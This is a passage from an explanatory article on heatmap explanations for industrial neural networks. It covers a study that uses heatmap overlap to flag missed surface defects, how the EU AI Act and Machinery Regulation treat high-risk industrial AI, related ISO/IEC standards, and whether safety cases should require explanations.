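Fresz and colleagues recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The study collects informed opinions and doesn't measure whether systems developed with explanations are safer.

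### A warning computed from two heatmaps

An explanation can also help detect possible errors while the system is running. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) uses heatmaps to flag parts that an inspection network has passed but may have misjudged. Software compares the heatmaps and produces a single number, so no person has to interpret them.

One of the two methods compared, Grad-CAM, gives separate heatmaps for the classes "defect" and "background" (no defect). The other, FullGrad, multiplies each input by its gradient and adds similar products for the biases in all layers. In the alarm unit with two sensors, gradient times input gave 3 and the bias would contribute −1, for a total equal to the actual output of 2. In Dong and colleagues' examples, the FullGrad heatmaps for the two classes are nearly identical and mark anything that stands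 out from the background.

Their idea is that a missed defect still leaves traces inside the network. FullGrad and the "defect" heatmap should then both mark the defect and overlap strongly. On a good part there is little for the "defect" heatmap to find, so the overlap should be small. The software reduces each heatmap to a region and computes

ΔIoU = IoU(defect region, FullGrad region) − IoU(background region, FullGrad region),

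where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap measure that Jia and colleagues used on the product photographs. If the FullGrad region has 100 pixels and the "defect" region has 120, of which they share 80, their IoU is 80/140 = 0.57. If the "background" region has 400 pixels and shares 20 with FullGrad, that IoU is 20/480 = 0.04. The difference is 0.53, and Dong and colleagues treat any passed part above 0.2 as suspicious.

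They also tried amplifying faint defects before computing the heatmaps. The software twice changes the picture slightly in the direction that raises the "defect" score.

They tested the warning on two public collections of surface-defect photographs, Kolektor SDD and Kolektor SDD2. The first has test pictures of 16 defective and 105 good parts, and the second has test pictures of 110 defective and 894 good parts. VGG16 is a standard convolutional network, and CBAM is an addition that helps it weight parts of the picture. The figures in the table are calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect passes.

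| Collection and network | Missed defects flagged | Good parts flagged | Good parts flagged per missed defect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDD, VGG16 | 1 of 1 | 21 of 105 | 21 |
| SDD2, VGG16 | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 6 |
| SDD2, VGG16 with CBAM | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 | 12 |
| SDD2, VGG16, amplified | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 28 |
| SDD2, VGG16 with CBAM, amplified | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 | 45 |

The last row is the basis for the paper's claim of 100% recall, meaning that no defective part was missed. The system achieved this by requesting a second inspection for 72% of the good parts it had passed. Picking the same share at random would have caught about 10 of the 14 defects initially missed, so the signal does carry information, but few production lines could reinspect that many parts. The result also rests on 110 defective parts, and by the same arithmetic as for the press, that many cases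 without a miss support a false negative rate below 2.7%.

Defects are rarer in a real factory, so inspectors would have to check more good parts for each defect found. Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective, and the rates in the second row apply. The network misses about 17 defective parts, and the warning catches 9 of them while flagging some 7,150 good parts. An inspector would look at nearly 800 good parts for each defect found, and after a few hundred in a row she might well stop looking closely.

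It is also unclear whether the heatmaps are needed. Dong and colleagues compare their signal with a simple rule that flags a part whenever the network's confidence is below 0.95. On SDD2 with VGG16, this rule found only 2 of the 19 missed defects, but it also flagged only 13 good parts. That is 6.5 good parts for each defect found, almost exactly the same ratio as for the heatmaps. Dong and colleagues take the low number of defects found as evidence that confidence can't identify the network's mistakes. A fair comparison, which the paper doesn't report, would raise the confidence threshold until the rule flagged 64 good parts, as the heatmaps did, and then count how many of the missed defects it found.

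Still, if the warning catches enough missed defects at a tolerable cost, neither heatmap has to show faithfully what the network used. The manufacturer can test the network and the warning together and count the defects that get past both. A safety claim based on that count needs just as many independent tests as any other safety claim.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Three of its articles concern understanding a system's output, but none requires a post-hoc explanation such as a heatmap.

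The European Commission's online text of *Article 13*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them, called deployers, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". An inspection system that gives only a score could therefore comply if the instructions make clear what the score means, how often it is wrong and under which conditions.

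Some readings give explanations a larger role. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, an engineering guide, says that explainability techniques contribute to the transparency the article requires and directly provide some of the required information, which makes them one way to comply. The article requires sufficient transparency, which is broader than explainability and can come partly from good test results, though Fresz and colleagues introduced part of their interviews by saying that the AI Act requires "sufficient" explainability.

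The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override it and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap would be such a tool, but the wording doesn't oblige a manufacturer to supply one. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for over-reliance. Heatmaps can make people more willing to follow wrong advice, so a manufacturer that adds them to help overseers interpret the output may make it harder for them to avoid over-reliance.

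Only the European Commission's *Article 86* gives anyone a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. An operator who wants to know why a housing was rejected has no such right. A worker might have it if the system made decisions about workers, because the article covers employment and the management of workers. Even then, the required explanation is different from attributing a score to pixels or sensor readings.

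### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the classification and the dates. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

The first is through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Under the Omnibus, a system used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

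The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation before the Omnibus became law, give examples. A system that detects wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone has a safety function. A system that improves combustion in a gas appliance has no safety function because its purpose is efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or start a fire.

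Inspection stations are harder to classify. According to the draft, a safety component is, or is intended to be, part of the regulated product. A camera that checks brake discs at the factory never becomes part of a car, so under this wording it probably isn't a safety component of the car, even though a missed crack could kill the driver. It might still be a safety component of the machine it is built into if its failure could endanger people. A system's legal class is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a plant needs for its own purposes.

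The second route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres. The list doesn't cover ordinary factories, but it may cover a neural network that protects part of an electricity supply. Article 86 explicitly excludes these infrastructure systems from its right to an explanation.

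The rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems classified through product law from 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed them partly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Systems on the market before these dates generally fall under the rules only after a significant change in their design. A manufacturer that retrains a network after changing the lamp will have to decide whether that counts as a significant change.

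### How the law treats machinery

The press guard is one of the clearest examples of a network with a safety function, but Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act won't apply to it directly. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. For high-risk systems in that part, only the classification rule and a few other provisions of the Act apply. The main requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive.

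The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those on risk management, transparency and human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection. Article 86 of the AI Act isn't among the provisions to be carried over. How much a manufacturer has to disclose about the output of a press guard will depend on the wording of the new requirements.

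Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, expects that machinery manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Act still applies directly to other products, such as pressure equipment. Articles 13 and 14 apply to a high-risk safety component of such equipment, although the Commission can limit specific requirements where the product's own law gives at least equal protection.

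The table applies these rules to some typical systems. The first two rows assume that the product needs a third-party assessment.

| System | Likely treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a press when it detects a hand | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | by 2 August 2028 |
| Network that shuts down an overheating pressure vessel | AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14 | 2 August 2028 |
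| Safety component in an electricity supply | AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86 | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that checks the colour of paint | Not high-risk | – |
| Agent that chooses which product to make next | Not high-risk if its failure endangers nobody | – |

### Standards for functional safety and AI

The law states requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to standards. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, describes risk factors and available methods for three situations: using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it informs engineers but doesn't set requirements that a product could meet or fail.

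A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is to follow it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series keeps the scope of the original document and should guide developers of safety-related systems. The third part, which contains application examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. A separate ISO/IEC specification, TS 6254, covers the aims of explainability and approaches to it.

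The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers in May 2026 to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The state of science presumably includes research on the weaknesses of heatmaps.

The second situation in the ISO/IEC report offers a way to avoid much of the problem. Besides the camera, the press could have a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them. If the curtain fails to detect 1 in 1,000 hands and the network misses 1 in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together for 1 in 100,000. The manufacturer then needs only about 300 successful tests to show that the network stays below 1 in 100. It must also show that the failures are independent, because steam or dust could affect both devices at once.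 If the curtain were good enough on its own, the safety of the press wouldn't depend on the network, and nobody would need to explain the network's decisions to show that the press is safe.

### Should a safety case have to include explanations?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence normally includes more than failure rates. Engineers also review designs and read program code, because a reviewer may find a flaw that the tests didn't trigger. No regulator expects a code review to yield a failure probability. Nobody can read a network's weights the way engineers read code, so explanations are among the few ways to look for flaws before they cause harm.

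This is the best argument for requiring explanations. At least one standard, ISO 21448 on the safety of road vehicles, already recommends analysing whether a network's decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts, according to Fresz and colleagues. Manufacturers can make the result a pass/fail criterion. A requirement would also make manufacturers search for spurious features when a high test score gives them no commercial reason to. Tests alone wouldn't have revealed the yellow cuff, because the people who planned the tests hadn't thought of it.

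The comparison with code review is imperfect because a reviewer reads the same code that the machine will run, whereas a heatmap may be unfaithful to the network, as Grad-CAM's apparently were for the two most accurate wafer networks. A pass/fail criterion based on such heatmaps could lead to rejecting a sound network or approving a dangerous one. Manufacturers could also try several methods and submit the most reassuring pictures, without intending to deceive anyone.

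A heatmap that shows no problem is also weak evidence, because some spurious features, such as fine noise, are barely visible in it. An auditor with limited time might read a hundred such heatmaps instead of asking for another thousand tests. Some experts in the Fraunhofer study preferred simple models that people can read directly, wherever these are good enough, and a few considered AI inappropriate for any high-risk use.

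The objections apply mainly to using heatmaps as proof of safety, and are much weaker against requiring manufacturers to search for hazards and report the results. The manufacturer would list the methods it used, the features it suspected, the tests it ran on each and any changes it made to the network. An auditor can repeat those tests without trusting the explanations. If the search finds nothing, the manufacturer still has to estimate the failure rate from ordinary tests, so it gains nothing by choosing an explanation method that makes the network look safe.

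For the press, the list would include the yellow cuff. If visitors without the jacket account for 1 in 200 reaches, 30,000 randomly chosen reaches would include about 150 by these visitors, too few to show that the system misses less than 2% of their hands. The manufacturer could run 3,000 tests with bare sleeves. If the system detects every hand, its miss rate for these visitors is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so they add at most 1 missed hand in 200,000 reaches, a twentieth of the permitted total.
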